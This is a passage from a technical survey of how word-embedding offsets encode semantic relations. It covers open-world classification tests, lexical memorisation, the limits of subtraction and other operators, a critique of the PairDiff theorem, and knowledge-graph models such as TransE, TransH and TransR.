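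They measured performance with the F-score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of pairs given a label that have that relation, and recall is the share of pairs with the relation that get the label. The average F-score was 0.97, compared with 0.84 for a baseline that labelled each group of offsets with its most common relation. Part-whole pairs also scored 0.97, although they had been scattered across several groups. The lowest score was 0.82, for the prefix *re-*. One reason is that *union* mostly occurs in texts about trade unions, while *reunion* occurs in texts about social gatherings.

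The average is high partly because the choice was easy. Three relations supplied about 91% of the pairs: kinds (*animal*, *dog*), parts, and actions with their objects (*zip*, *coat*). The action-object relation is the only one of the nine that goes from a verb to a noun, so a classifier can identify it from the word classes alone, without knowing which objects go with which actions.

### Adding unrelated pairs

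An open-world test includes pairs that have none of the listed relations. Vylomova and colleagues trained a separate yes-or-no classifier for each relation and added as many random word pairs to the test as there were related pairs. They checked by hand every random pair that a classifier accepted, because some might be related by accident.

The part-whole classifier had a precision of only 0.13, so about 87 of every 100 pairs it accepted were wrong, including (*series*, *radio*). The past-tense classifier accepted (*turn*, *took*), and the third-person classifier accepted (*have*, *works*). These two classifiers had learned which grammatical forms to accept, but not that both words must be forms of the same verb.

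To correct this, Vylomova and colleagues retrained the classifiers with two kinds of wrong pair. Reversed pairs, such as (*cockpit*, *airplane*), teach the classifier the direction of the relation. Shuffled pairs combine the first word of one pair with the second word of another, so the word classes are right but the relation doesn't hold between the words.

| Relation | Precision before | Recall before | Precision after | Recall after |
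|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Part | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Action and object | 0.44 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Past tense | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Collective noun | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| Prefix *re-* | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.13 |

Precision for part-whole pairs rose to 0.95, so the offsets contain information that the original classifier had not used. But the retrained classifiers also rejected more correct pairs. The collective-noun classifier accepted (*herd*, *horses*) but rejected (*run*, *salmon*) and (*party*, *jays*).

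This test is still easier than searching a whole vocabulary, where unrelated pairs vastly outnumber related ones. Jadhav and colleagues repeated their grouping experiment after adding every pair of words from each dataset that occurred together in a Wikipedia sentence. This produced 369,688 pairs from the Google words and 9.1 million from the other set. The V-measure fell to 0.003 and 0.0008. These scores exaggerate the failure, because a perfect score required all the unlabelled pairs to form a single group, and there is no reason for their offsets to be alike.

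In a second, more informative experiment, they took the roughly 107 million ordered pairs formed by 10,354 words and searched near the average offset of each of 13 relations for new examples. For each relation, they checked the group of offsets that contained the most known examples. All seven new gender pairs were correct, including (*spokesman*, *spokeswoman*). Only two of the 19 new nationality pairs were correct, and the errors included (*Denmark*, *Swedish*). None of the seven new plural pairs was correct. For example, (*pineapple*, *melons*) and (*cake*, *melons*) go from a singular to a plural but change the noun.

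### Lexical memorisation

A classifier can also succeed by remembering words. If it has seen (*cat*, *animal*), (*dog*, *animal*) and (*pig*, *animal*), it may learn to accept any pair that ends in *animal*. Levy, Remus and colleagues (2015), in *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?*, call this lexical memorisation.

Levy and colleagues used five sets of word pairs, with each pair labelled by whether the first word implies the second. Two sets were designed around words and their categories, while the other three cover broader kinds of inference, such as from cause to effect. The researchers first trained classifiers using only the second word of each pair. These classifiers had no embeddings, so their only information about a word was how often it had appeared in correct pairs. They reached an F-score of 0.960 on the largest set, and adding information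 about both words' contexts did not improve it. On the other four sets, adding this information raised the F-score by between 0.07 and 0.16.

To deal with memorisation, Levy and colleagues split the vocabulary. They assigned each word to either training or testing and discarded every pair with one word from each, which removed about half the data. The best F-score on the largest set fell to 0.665. *3D-EX* (2023), which presents a dataset of dictionary definitions and examples, describes such a split as the usual remedy.

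Even with a split vocabulary, the classifiers made little use of the first word. In four of the five sets, a classifier that saw only the second word's vector came within 0.05 of the best result. It could still recognise the kind of word that names a category, even though it could no longer recognise *animal* itself. Category words often follow *other* or *any*, or come before *such as*.

To confirm this, Levy and colleagues combined the first word of one correct pair with the second word of another, making pairs such as (*banana*, *animal*). Across all their datasets and methods, classifiers accepted these mismatched pairs at about 0.935 times the rate at which they accepted correct pairs. A classifier that accepted 80% of the correct pairs would therefore accept about 75% of the mismatched ones.

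Vylomova and colleagues split the vocabulary too, and gradually added random pairs to the test set until there were five times as many random pairs as original ones. The ordinary classifiers' precision fell quickly. The classifiers trained on reversed and shuffled pairs lost little precision, but their recall was much lower. When the test set had the most random pairs, they had a higher F-score than the ordinary classifiers.

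The split is still necessary with newer models. Cao and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Ravichander and colleagues with BERT, an early language model. A classifier recognised categories with over 90% accuracy when one word of the pair had appeared in its training data, but with less than 60% accuracy, close to chance, when both words were new.

*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (Diera and Scherp, 2026) reports better results with Llama 3.1 8B, even though the training and test words were kept separate and unrelated pairs were included. At the best layer for each relation, a linear classifier identified 98% of opposites, 75% of more general terms (*dog*, *animal*) and 74% of synonyms. However, the classifier used the model's average internal vector for a sentence containing both words, such as "A and B are connected", rather than an offset.

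### Why a linear classifier misses the match between words

The algebra explains why the first word made so little difference. Let $x$ and $y$ be the vectors of the two words. A linear classifier multiplies the offset by a vector of weights $u$ and adds a constant $c$:

$$u \cdot (y - x) + c = u \cdot y - u \cdot x + c.$$

The classifier adds a score for the second word to a score for the first. If *cat* and *banana* have similar scores, it must also give (*cat*, *animal*) and (*banana*, *animal*) similar scores. It can't test whether the two words in a pair are related, whatever its weights.

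Concatenation, which places the two vectors end to end, does not solve the problem. It only allows the classifier to use different weights for the two words, giving $u \cdot x + w \cdot y + c$. Levy and colleagues show the same thing by comparing a new pair with a training pair $(x_s, y_s)$. The dot product of the two offsets is

$$(y - x) \cdot (y_s - x_s) = x \cdot x_s + y \cdot y_s - x \cdot y_s - y \cdot x_s.$$

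For concatenated vectors, only the first two terms remain. Neither version contains $x \cdot y$, the similarity between the two words of the new pair.

If all the vectors have length 1, more similar words have shorter offsets, so a non-linear classifier can still use this similarity. Levy and colleagues tried two such classifiers, which accepted mismatched pairs only 0.618 times as often as correct ones. But the overall scores improved only slightly, since similarity doesn't determine which relation holds. For example, *cat* is similar to both *dog* and *animal*.

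Levy and colleagues suspect that embeddings may lack the information needed to recover the relation. In the phrase "animals such as cats", *such* counts as a context word for both *animals* and *cats*. Each word's vector records that the word occurred near *such*, but neither vector records that the two words occurred in the same phrase.

Another option is to multiply the numbers in one vector by those in the other. Cao and colleagues score a pair as $x^\top W_r\, y$, where the matrix $W_r$ contains a weight for each product. Unlike a weighted sum of the two vectors, this score can depend on whether particular features of the two words occur together.

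### The lost midpoint

Some of the missing information is lost in the subtraction itself. Two vectors of 300 numbers contain 600 numbers in total, but their offset contains only 300. The other 300 describe the midpoint between the words. If $m = (x + y)/2$ is the midpoint and $d = y - x$ is the offset, then

$$x = m - \tfrac{1}{2}d, \qquad y = m + \tfrac{1}{2}d.$$

We need both the midpoint $m$ and the offset $d$ to recover the two words. Adding the same vector to both word vectors moves the midpoint but leaves the offset unchanged, so pairs in different parts of the space can have the same offset.

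In the invented example from the first section, *man* was at (1, 3) and *woman* at (3, 1), so their offset was (2, −2) and their midpoint (2, 2). Suppose *desk* is at (7, 5) and *river* at (9, 3). Their offset is also (2, −2), but their midpoint is (8, 4). A program that receives only the offset can't determine which pair it came from, so it must give both pairs the same label. Exact matches are unlikely in real embeddings, but a search through 107 million pairs finds many near matches, such as (*cake*, *melons*) among the plurals.

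The midpoint reflects what the two words have in common, which can be essential to the relation. *ICA Lens* (2026) splits the embeddings of a Qwen language model into interpretable components. For one pair of occupation words, it finds that both words share components related to the occupation, while a gender component distinguishes them. Subtracting one embedding from the other keeps the gender difference but largely cancels the shared occupation.

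### Subtraction compared with other operators

Concatenation keeps the midpoint, so we might expect it to work better than subtraction. *Compositional Approaches for Representing Relations Between Words* (Hakami and Bollegala, 2017) compares these two methods with addition and with multiplying the vectors position by position.

They used four tests. In the SAT questions, from an American college admission exam, a program must choose which of several word pairs has the same relation as a given pair. For example, *ostrich* is to *bird* as *lion* is to *cat*, because both are large members of their group. In the classification test, each word pair from Vylomova and colleagues gets the label of the other pair most similar to it. The last two tests each use a knowledge graph with entity vectors from TransE and measure Hits@10, the share of hidden entities that a program ranks in its top ten.

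| Operator | SAT questions | Classification | WordNet facts (WN18) | Freebase facts (FB15k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | 41.8% | 87.4% | 11.3% | 44.4% |
| Concatenation | 38.1% | 83.7% | 2.8% | 29.5% |
| Addition | 31.1% | 79.3% | 1.9% | 21.7% |
| Multiplication | 27.9% | 79.2% | 54.9% | 50.7% |

Subtraction did best on the first two tests, although the differences on the SAT questions were not statistically significant. Discarding the midpoint can help when the pairs come from different topics, because it removes much of each pair's topic before the comparison. Comparing two concatenated pairs mostly measures whether *ostrich* is like *lion* and *bird* is like *cat*.

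Much of a method's score on the classification test can come from something other than the relation between the words. Adding two word vectors discards their difference and gives the same result in either order, yet it led to the correct label for 79.3% of pairs. Hakami and Bollegala don't report preventing word overlap between pairs, so the most similar pair may often have shared a word with the one being classified.

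Multiplication did best on the knowledge graphs, even though TransE learns its vectors by adding and subtracting. Hakami and Bollegala explain this by looking at how the program ranks candidates. Let $r$ be the average offset of the relation, $h$ the known first entity and $t$ a candidate for the second. With subtraction, the program compares $r$ with $t - h$:

$$r \cdot (t - h) = r \cdot t - r \cdot h.$$

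The last term is the same for every candidate, so the first entity doesn't affect the ranking, and the same capitals rank highest for every country. This holds exactly for dot products, but the cosine that Hakami and Bollegala used also divides by the length of $t - h$, which gives the first entity some effect. With multiplication, the score is $\sum_i r_i h_i t_i$, so the first entity affects the weight of each number in the candidate's vector. TransE's own method also avoids the problem, because it measures each candidate's distance from $h + r$.

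Subtraction also did well in *An Investigation on Word Embedding Offset Clustering as Relationship Classification* (Gohourou and Kuwabara, 2023), which compared six operators by grouping word pairs from Google's analogy test without labels. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best grouping method scored 0.85 with subtraction and between 0.23 and 0.35 with the other five operators. The operator that scored 0.35 was subtraction with the minus signs removed from the result, so the direction of the offset matters a great deal for these pairs.

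Operators can also be combined. The baseline classifiers in *RelBERT* (2023) use subtraction or concatenation, and some also use the product of the two vectors because earlier research had found that this improved results.

### A theorem in favour of subtraction

Hakami, Bollegala and Hayashi (2017), in *Why PairDiff works?*, tried to prove that subtraction is a good choice. They started from a general formula for turning the vectors of two words, $h$ and $t$, into a vector for their relation:

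$$r(h, t) = h^\top A\, t + P h + Q t.$$

The first term contains weighted products of the numbers in $h$ and $t$, while the matrices $P$ and $Q$ transform each word's vector separately. Subtraction is the case where $A$ is zero, $P$ leaves $h$ unchanged and $Q$ reverses the sign of $t$. A good formula should give similar results for word pairs that share a relation and different results for pairs that don't. The loss is therefore the squared distance between results for pairs that share a relation, minus the squared distance between results for pairs that don't.

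The theorem states that the expected loss does not depend on $A$ under three assumptions:

- Different dimensions of the embeddings are uncorrelated.
- Each dimension has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
- The word pairs are independent of one another.

If this is right, the products make no difference and we can leave them out.

The first assumption is roughly true of individual words. Hakami and colleagues measured the correlations between dimensions in six types of embedding, and the highest average was 0.082. But the proof also assumes that different dimensions are uncorrelated between the two words of a pair, and they did not measure those correlations.

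A more serious problem is that the proof sets $\mathbb{E}[h_i t_i] = 1$ on the grounds that each dimension has a variance of 1. That variance implies only that $\mathbb{E}[h_i^2] = 1$. The average of $h_i t_i$ is the correlation between the two words of a pair in dimension $i$. For example, if the values of $h_i$ and $t_i$ in four pairs are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, but their average product is 0. The average product can equal 1 only if the two words have the same value in every pair. If that were true in every dimension, the two words would have identical vectors and every offset would be zero.

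Without this step, the terms the proof tries to cancel do not disappear. For a single weight $a$ in $A$ that multiplies $h_i t_i$, the expected squared distance between matching pairs includes

$$2a^2\left(\mathbb{E}[h_i^2 t_i^2] - \mathbb{E}[h_i t_i]^2\right),$$

which is $2a^2$ in the example.

The third assumption can make the conclusion true, but only trivially. If the two pairs in every comparison are independent, and matching and non-matching comparisons draw on the same pairs, then matching pairs are no more alike than any others. The two expected distances are then equal, so the loss is zero whatever formula we use. Hakami and colleagues find that the expected loss is zero for any $P$ and $Q$ once $A$ is zero, so even if the proof were correct, the theorem would give no reason to prefer subtraction to addition.

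Their experiment provides better evidence. They trained the formula on about 48,000 comparisons between matching pairs from BATS, along with non-matching ones, using a penalty to keep $A$ small. They also limited $P$ and $Q$ to scaling each vector by a single number, $p$ or $q$. With all six types of embedding, $A$ shrank towards zero and $p$ became approximately $-q$, which is subtraction up to a constant factor. The penalty partly explains why $A$ shrank, but nothing in the set-up forced $p$ and $q$ to have opposite signs. Among weighted sums of two word vectors, subtraction therefore seems to separate the relations in BATS best. On the SAT questions, the trained formula did about as well as subtraction, which answered 35.2% correctly with the same 50-dimensional embeddings, compared with about 20% for guessing.

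## What happens when two words are related in several ways?

Two words have only one offset, the difference between their embeddings, even if they are related in several ways. A kitten is both the young of a cat and smaller than a cat, so the same offset corresponds to both relations. It can't represent both if different relations need different representations. It may still contain evidence of each, which a program can check for with a separate test per relation. But someone has to choose the relations in advance, and the program can learn to distinguish two of them only if some word pairs have one without the other.

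### The kitten and the cat

Allen and Hospedales explained analogies by saying that the same added and subtracted words turn *man* into *king* and *woman* into *queen*. In his doctoral thesis, Allen (2022), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation*, gives several reasons to doubt that this explanation covers every relation. One of them is the pair (*kitten*, *cat*), and the argument goes as follows:

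- The pair has two relations, young-of and smaller-than.
- The relations are not equivalent, because other pairs have only one of them. For example, a pony is smaller than a horse but is not a young horse.
- If the offset represents the relation, then $v_{\text{cat}} - v_{\text{kitten}}$ represents both young-of and smaller-than.
- The two relations therefore have the same representation for this pair, although they are different relations.

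Allen concludes that offsets can't represent every type of relation if different relations between the same two words must have different representations. Someone who only wants to complete analogies can reject that condition, because a program can get from *puppy* to *dog* by adding one offset that combines the increases in age and size. But naming the relation behind an offset requires separating the two changes.

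Any formula that computes a relation's vector from only the embeddings of two words has the same problem as subtraction. Hakami and colleagues contrast this approach with learning a vector for the relation separately from the words, as TransE does. They point out that computing the vector from the two embeddings implicitly assumes that only one relation holds between the words. A formula gives one output for each input. Concatenating the embeddings of *kitten* and *cat* keeps the midpoint that subtraction discards, but it still gives one result for the pair. To produce different results for young-of and smaller-than, the formula needs another input that specifies the relation.

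### Why one vector per relation merges relations

We might expect TransE to avoid this problem because it learns a vector for each relation instead of computing one for each pair. But TransE tries to make $h + r \approx t$ for every true fact. If it fits both facts about kittens exactly, then

$$v_{\text{kitten}} + r_{\text{young}} = v_{\text{cat}} \quad\text{and}\quad v_{\text{kitten}} + r_{\text{smaller}} = v_{\text{cat}}.$$

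Subtracting one equation from the other gives $r_{\text{young}} = r_{\text{smaller}}$. A single pair with both relations therefore makes the two vectors equal, and the model can't distinguish the relations for any other pair. If it fits the fact that a pony is smaller than a horse, it also implies, falsely, that a pony is the young of a horse.

Such pairs are common in knowledge graphs. *TranS* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2022) gives the example of the Indian film *Indramalati*. Jyoti Prasad Agarwala was its composer, producer, screenwriter, editor and director. If the vectors fit these five facts exactly, all five relations would have the same vector, so the director of any other film would also have to be its composer.

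Real models don't fit every fact exactly. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|r_1 - r_2\| \le \|h + r_1 - t\| + \|h + r_2 - t\|.$$

If a pair of words has both relations, the distance between the two relation vectors can't exceed the sum of the model's errors on that pair. If the vectors are 3 units apart, for example, the two errors must total at least 3. A model trained on many facts can keep the vectors apart and fit the shared pairs badly if there are few of them, but when most pairs have both relations, it can reduce its total error by moving the vectors together.

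Longer chains of facts cause a similar problem, which Kim and Kim (2026), in *Pattern Over-Generalization of Knowledge Graph Embedding*, call over-generalisation. Suppose a person wrote one film and acted in another, and the second film is the prequel of the first. If TransE fits these three facts exactly, the vectors for written-by and acted-in add up to the vector for prequel. TransE must then predict that any film a writer has acted in is a prequel to any film they have written. This is true in only a few cases in Freebase, the source of FB15k.

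Kim and Kim collected the conclusions that such rare patterns lead to and compared how well models fit the true and false ones. With TransE, the average error for true conclusions was 92.7% of the average error for false ones, so the model fit the true ones only slightly better. Three later models did little better, at 91.0% to 92.1%.

### Why standard tests can miss the problem

In the knowledge-graph literature, "multiplicity" means that several relations hold between the same two entities. According to *3D Rotation and Translation for Hyperbolic Knowledge Graph Embedding* (Zhu and Shimodaira, 2023), TransE and the rotation-based model QuatE can't represent multiplicity, but RotH, which works in a curved space, and the paper's own model, 3H-TH, can.

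The next test used FB15k and measured the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the correct entity's rank and equals 1 if the correct entity always comes first. On relations with multiplicity, TransE scored 0.643, QuatE 0.683, RotH 0.686 and 3H-TH 0.704. The differences are small. TransE also did better on these relations than on FB15k as a whole, where it scored 0.463.

This is probably because the test hides an entity rather than a relation. Suppose the training data include the fact that Agarwala produced *Indramalati*, and the test question is who directed it. A model that confuses directors with producers will give the right answer. The confusion causes errors only for films whose director and producer are different people. A more direct test would be to give the model two entities and have it predict which relations hold between them.

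### The offset as a sum of relation directions

The results above follow from the fact that each pair has one offset. A common way to interpret that offset relies on an additional assumption, namely that it is a sum of relation directions:

$$v_y - v_x = c_1 r_1 + c_2 r_2 + \dots + c_n r_n + e.$$

Here each $r_k$ is the direction for one relation, $c_k$ is the amount of that direction in the offset, and $e$ is the remainder. If $e$ can be anything, the equation is true of every offset, because we can set every $c_k$ to zero and let $e$ be the whole offset. So the additive model is informative only if a few directions account for most of the offset.

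This idea has some support. *Neural Latent Relational Analysis to Capture Lexical Semantic Relations* (2018) describes the offset method as treating a relation as a change in several topic dimensions at once. In the attribute model of Korchinski and colleagues, the effects of different attributes add up, so the offset from *man* to *queen* is the sum of the offsets for becoming royal and becoming female. But attributes of single words differ from relations between words, and real attributes may not act independently.

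Suppose the additive model is right, and take an invented space with three dimensions. Let the direction for age be $a = (1, 0, 0)$ and the direction for size be $s = (0, 1, 0)$. Let the offset from *kitten* to *cat* be

$$(2, 1, 0.5) = 2a + s + (0, 0, 0.5).$$

A cat is both older and larger than a kitten, and the remainder stands for other differences in how people write about cats and kittens. The offset has a length of $\sqrt{5.25} \approx 2.29$, so its cosines with the two directions are

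$$\cos(\text{offset}, a) = \frac{2}{2.29} \approx 0.87, \qquad \cos(\text{offset}, s) = \frac{1}{2.29} \approx 0.44.$$

A program that names the nearest direction will report age and omit size, even though the offset contains a full unit of size. The higher cosine for age means only that these two words differ more along that direction, not that "young of" describes kittens more accurately than "smaller than".

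### Why the sum has several solutions

Reporting every direction in the sum instead of just the nearest seems like an easy solution. But the amounts may not be unique. Add a third direction for growth, which makes something older and larger at the same time, as from *seedling* to *tree*:

$$m = \frac{a + s}{\sqrt{2}} \approx (0.71, 0.71, 0).$$

We can now write the same vector in two ways:

$$2a + s = a + \sqrt{2}\,m.$$

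In fact, there are infinitely many ways, because for any number $c$

$$2a + s = (2 - c)\,a + (1 - c)\,s + c\sqrt{2}\,m.$$

| Value of $c$ | Amount of age | Amount of size | Amount of growth | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | (2, 1, 0) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 | (2, 1, 0) |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | 2.83 | (2, 1, 0) |

With $c = 1$, the amount of size is zero. With $c = 2$, it is negative, as if a cat were smaller than a kitten, and the growth direction makes up the difference. All three rows describe the same vector, so we can't tell from the offset which one is right. The nearest direction is now $m$, which has a cosine of 0.93 with the offset, so the program that reported age will now report growth.

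A rule can select one of the solutions, but not necessarily the one we want. For example, we could choose the solution whose amounts have the smallest total, ignoring signs. The totals in the table are 3, 2.41 and 3.83, and no other value of $c$ gives less than 2.41, so this rule selects $c = 1$, the description without size. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a vector as a sum of a few learned directions, often use a rule of this kind.

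The amounts are unique if we fix a rule for the remainder and the directions are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. A space with 50 dimensions can have at most 50 linearly independent directions. Researchers have often used 50 to 100 dimensions for FB15k, which has 1,345 relations. If every relation has its own direction, many of the directions must be combinations of others.

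### Testing for each relation separately

There is a good reply to Allen's argument. A program doesn't have to choose one relation for an offset, or divide the offset into parts. It can ask a separate yes-or-no question about each relation $k$:

$$u_k \cdot (v_y - v_x) > b_k.$$

The vector $u_k$ is the direction along which the test measures an offset, and $b_k$ is the threshold. In the invented space, the test for young-of can use $u = (1, 0, 0)$ and a threshold of 1.5, and the test for smaller-than can use $u = (0, 1, 0)$ and a threshold of 0.5. The offset from *kitten* to *cat* is (2, 1, 0.5), which passes both tests. If the offset from *pony* to *horse* is (0, 1, 0.5), it passes only the test for smaller-than. Adding a growth direction doesn't change either result, because each test depends only on its own dot product.

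A threshold also suits the relation "smaller than" better than a fixed vector does. A mouse is smaller than a cat by one amount and smaller than an elephant by another, and both offsets can exceed the threshold without being equal.

The reply shows that a program can find several relations in a single offset. Allen's argument therefore rules out treating the offset as the representation of each relation, but not using it as evidence for each one. The yes-or-no classifiers of Vylomova and colleagues used offsets this way, although each pair in their data had only one relation.

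Separate tests fail if the relations always occur together. Suppose we estimate the young-of direction by averaging the offsets between young and adult animals, and get (2, 1, 0), where the 1 comes from the adults being larger. If *kitten* and *cat* have this same offset, their score along this direction is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. Now suppose *mouse* and *elephant* differ only in size, with an offset of (0, 5, 0). Their score is also 5, so the test can't rule out that a mouse is a young elephant. More pairs like *kitten* and *cat* won't correct this. The program needs pairs like *pony* and *horse*, labelled as smaller but not young, to learn to ignore size.

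If two relations hold for exactly the same pairs of words, no set of examples can separate them. "Capital of" and "seat of government of" hold for almost all the same pairs. Paris is both for France, but the capital of the Netherlands is Amsterdam and its government sits in The Hague. A program has to learn the difference from a handful of such exceptions, and noise in a few embeddings could easily hide it.

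We also need to know the directions in advance. Every offset perfectly matches its own direction, so a match can help us identify the relation only if the direction comes from other word pairs whose relation we already know.

Allen and colleagues describe the shared offset as a necessary but not sufficient condition for a context-shift relation, so even a good test can accept unrelated words.

### TransH: a projection for each relation

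Wang, Zhang and colleagues introduced TransH in *Knowledge Graph Embedding by Translating on Hyperplanes* in 2014, a year after TransE. TransH represents an entity differently for each relation. They mainly wanted to solve TransE's problems with one-to-many and similar relations, but their method is also relevant to pairs with several relations.

Each relation has a vector $d_r$, which plays the same role as the relation vector in TransE, and a vector $w_r$ of length 1, which is a direction to ignore. Before comparing two entities, the model removes this direction from both:

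$$h_\perp = h - (w_r \cdot h)\,w_r, \qquad t_\perp = t - (w_r \cdot t)\,w_r.$$

This projects the entities onto a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space. The error for a fact is then

$$\|h_\perp + d_r - t_\perp\|^2.$$

In the invented space, we can make young-of ignore size by setting $w = (0, 1, 0)$. The offset from *kitten* to *cat* then becomes (2, 0, 0.5), which we can use as the vector for young-of. We can make smaller-than ignore age by setting $w = (1, 0, 0)$, which gives it the vector (0, 1, 0.5). Both facts about kittens now have an error of zero, and the relations have different vectors. The offset from *pony* to *horse*, (0, 1, 0.5), fits smaller-than exactly. Under young-of, this offset projects to (0, 0, 0.5), which is 2 units from the relation's vector, so the model can reject the claim that a pony is a young horse.

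Researchers disagree about whether TransH solves the problem. *Exploring the Combination of Contextual Word Embeddings and Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2020) credits it with extending TransE to multiple relations between entities. Zhang and colleagues argue that it doesn't, because it still has only one vector per relation. The example shows that this objection is too strong, since one vector per relation is enough if each relation also has its own projection.

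However, TransH doesn't recover any information that subtraction discards. We can rewrite the error as

$$\|d_r - (o - (w_r \cdot o)\,w_r)\|^2, \qquad o = t - h,$$

which depends on the two entities only through their offset $o$. TransH is therefore a set of separate tests on one offset, and two pairs with the same offset get the same results on all of them.

It also lets each relation ignore only one direction. The pony example worked because its third number, 0.5, happened to match the one for *kitten* and *cat*. If it had been −1, the pair would have had an error distance of 1.5 for smaller-than, even though the size difference was exactly right. In a space with 100 dimensions, the offsets of all the pairs in a relation still have to agree in the other 99.

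### TransR: a matrix for each relation

In 2015, Lin, Liu and colleagues, in *Learning Entity and Relation Embeddings for Knowledge Graph Completion*, went further with TransR. They reasoned that an entity has many aspects and that each relation concerns only some of them. TransR therefore gives each relation a matrix $M_r$, which transforms both entities before the model compares them:

$$\|h M_r + r - t M_r\|^2.$$

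A matrix can remove or shrink many directions at once. The matrix for smaller-than could keep only size, so the other differences between ponies and horses wouldn't matter. As with TransH, the error depends on the entities only through their offset, because $t M_r - h M_r = (t - h) M_r$.

Different vectors aren't enough to separate two relations, though. Suppose young-of has a matrix that leaves every vector unchanged and smaller-than has one that doubles every vector. To fit the offset (2, 1, 0.5) exactly, young-of needs the vector (2, 1, 0.5) and smaller-than needs (4, 2, 1). Both relations then hold only for pairs with that offset, so they can't hold for different pairs. The same happens with any two invertible matrices (matrices whose effect we can undo). To separate the relations, at least one matrix has to discard part of the offset or shrink it so much that it hardly affects the error.

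Lin and colleagues also dealt with the reverse problem, in which one named relation covers several kinds of offset. They grouped the offsets that TransE had learned for each relation and gave each group its own vector. For the Freebase relation "contains", the groups included continents with countries (Africa and Congo), countries with cities (Italy and Perugia), and countries with universities (Sweden and Lund University).

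### How many shared pairs merge two relations?

If TransE fits two relations exactly and they share even one pair of words, it gives them the same vector. In a space with $d$ dimensions, an exact fit to one pair gives $d$ equations, and TransE has only $d$ numbers per relation, so the pair determines all of them. A model with more numbers per relation can fit the same pair in several ways.

For example, some models rotate the first entity and then add a vector. *DualE* combines these operations, and *HousE* (2022) explains why this helps. Whatever rotation $R$ we choose, we can set

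$$r = t - R\,h,$$

and the model will take $h$ to $t$. Young-of and smaller-than can therefore use different rotations and different vectors while both fit the pair (*kitten*, *cat*).

For models that multiply the first entity by a matrix, we can count how many shared pairs it takes. Suppose young-of has the matrix $L_1$, smaller-than has $L_2$, and both take *kitten* to *cat*. Then

$$(L_1 - L_2)\,v_{\text{kitten}} = 0.$$

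This constrains the matrices only on *kitten*, and they can still map *pony* to different vectors. Each further shared pair adds an equation of the same kind. If the first words of $d$ shared pairs are linearly independent, every vector in the space is a linear combination of them, so $L_1 - L_2$ maps every vector to zero and the matrices are equal.

Kim and Kim prove a more general version for chains of relations. If the model also adds a vector, it treats a pattern as universal only once the pattern holds for $d + 1$ linearly independent entities. In a 50-dimensional space, that is 51 entities, whereas TransE needs one. They see requiring more examples as an advantage. The proof assumes an exact fit, so real models won't change abruptly at the 51st example.

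The extra freedom also makes a relation harder to learn. With 50 dimensions, TransR has 2,550 adjustable numbers for each relation, while FB15k has an average of about 359 training facts per relation. A model with so many adjustable numbers can fit chance patterns in the training data that don't hold elsewhere.

### Results and cost

The next table compares the three models on FB15k and WN18, a set of WordNet facts. The training times are approximate.

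| Model | Numbers per relation, with 50 dimensions | Training time | Hits@10, FB15k | Hits@10, WN18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 50 | 5 minutes | 47.1% | 89.2% |
| TransH | 100 | 30 minutes | 64.4% | 82.3% |
| TransR | 2,550 | 3 hours | 68.7% | 92.0% |

On FB15k, TransH did much better than TransE. It was particularly good at finding a director's films, scoring 80.2% compared with 50.5% for TransE. But TransH did worse than TransE on WN18. Wang and colleagues suggest that ignoring the differences between relations does little harm on WN18 because it has only 18 relations.

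Some of the improvement on FB15k comes from better training. Wang and colleagues also changed how the program makes false facts, so that fewer would be true by accident. Without this change, TransH scored 58.5%. They copied the TransE score from the original paper instead of training TransE again. When Zhu and Shimodaira trained their own version of TransE, with an added bias for each entity, it scored 69.7% with only 32 dimensions. They describe a test that hides only the second entity, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the gap between TransE and TransR is probably much smaller than the table suggests.

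These scores are also weak evidence that TransH and TransR separate relations that share pairs. The test hides an entity, as in the experiment on multiplicity. Every false fact used to train the two models has a wrong entity, so neither model learns directly from an example like "a pony is the young of a horse", in which only the relation differs from the true fact "a pony is smaller than a horse".

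The evidence for *TranS* is limited in the same way, because its score covers all the facts in the test, not just those about entities with several relations. Zhang and colleagues represent a relation as a sum of three parts, two of which depend on the entities, so the same relation can have a different vector for each pair. On a set of 17 million Wikidata facts, *TranS* had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.688, a small improvement over the 0.678 of a similar model with a single vector for each relation.

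Full matrices have become rare. Kim and Kim attribute this to their being slower, using more memory and being likely to overfit, problems that Hakami and colleagues also note. RESCAL, an older model with a full matrix for each relation, scored 44.1% on FB15k, below TransE. After about 40 hours of training, the neural tensor network, a more complex model, told true facts from false ones with 66.5% accuracy, compared with 87.3% for TransE after five minutes.

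Kim and Kim reduce the number of parameters by having all relations share one part of the matrix. The other part, specific to each relation, is a product of a few reflections. With FB15k's 1,345 relations, 50 dimensions and four reflections per relation, the matrices would need about 270,000 numbers instead of 3.4 million. In their test on rare patterns, the model separated true conclusions from false ones slightly better than TransE did. Its average error for true conclusions was 86.9% of that for false ones, compared with 92.7% for TransE.

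All these models learn their projections or matrices from many facts with labelled relations. The embeddings of *kitten* and *cat* alone aren't enough, because those two vectors don't show whether a program should ignore age or size.

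## What is found when an offset is broken into readable parts?

An offset breaks into contexts, attributes or topics, depending on the directions we use to read it, but not into named relations. The individual numbers in an offset can't be interpreted on their own, because training could have produced quite different numbers that fit the text equally well. To read an offset, we therefore need directions whose meaning we know or can work out. Researchers have tried context words, attributes such as "has wings", and directions learned by a sparse autoencoder.

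### Why the coordinates have no meaning of their own

Word2vec and GloVe use word vectors only through their dot products with context vectors. If we multiply every word vector by an invertible matrix $C$, we can undo the effect by multiplying every context vector by the transposed inverse of $C$:

$$(C\,v_w) \cdot (C^{-\top} v'_c) = v_w \cdot v'_c.$$

The new vectors give the same predictions as the old ones, so they are an equally good solution. *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (Carrington, Bharath and Preston, 2019) shows that this applies to word2vec, GloVe and older methods that factorise a table of counts.

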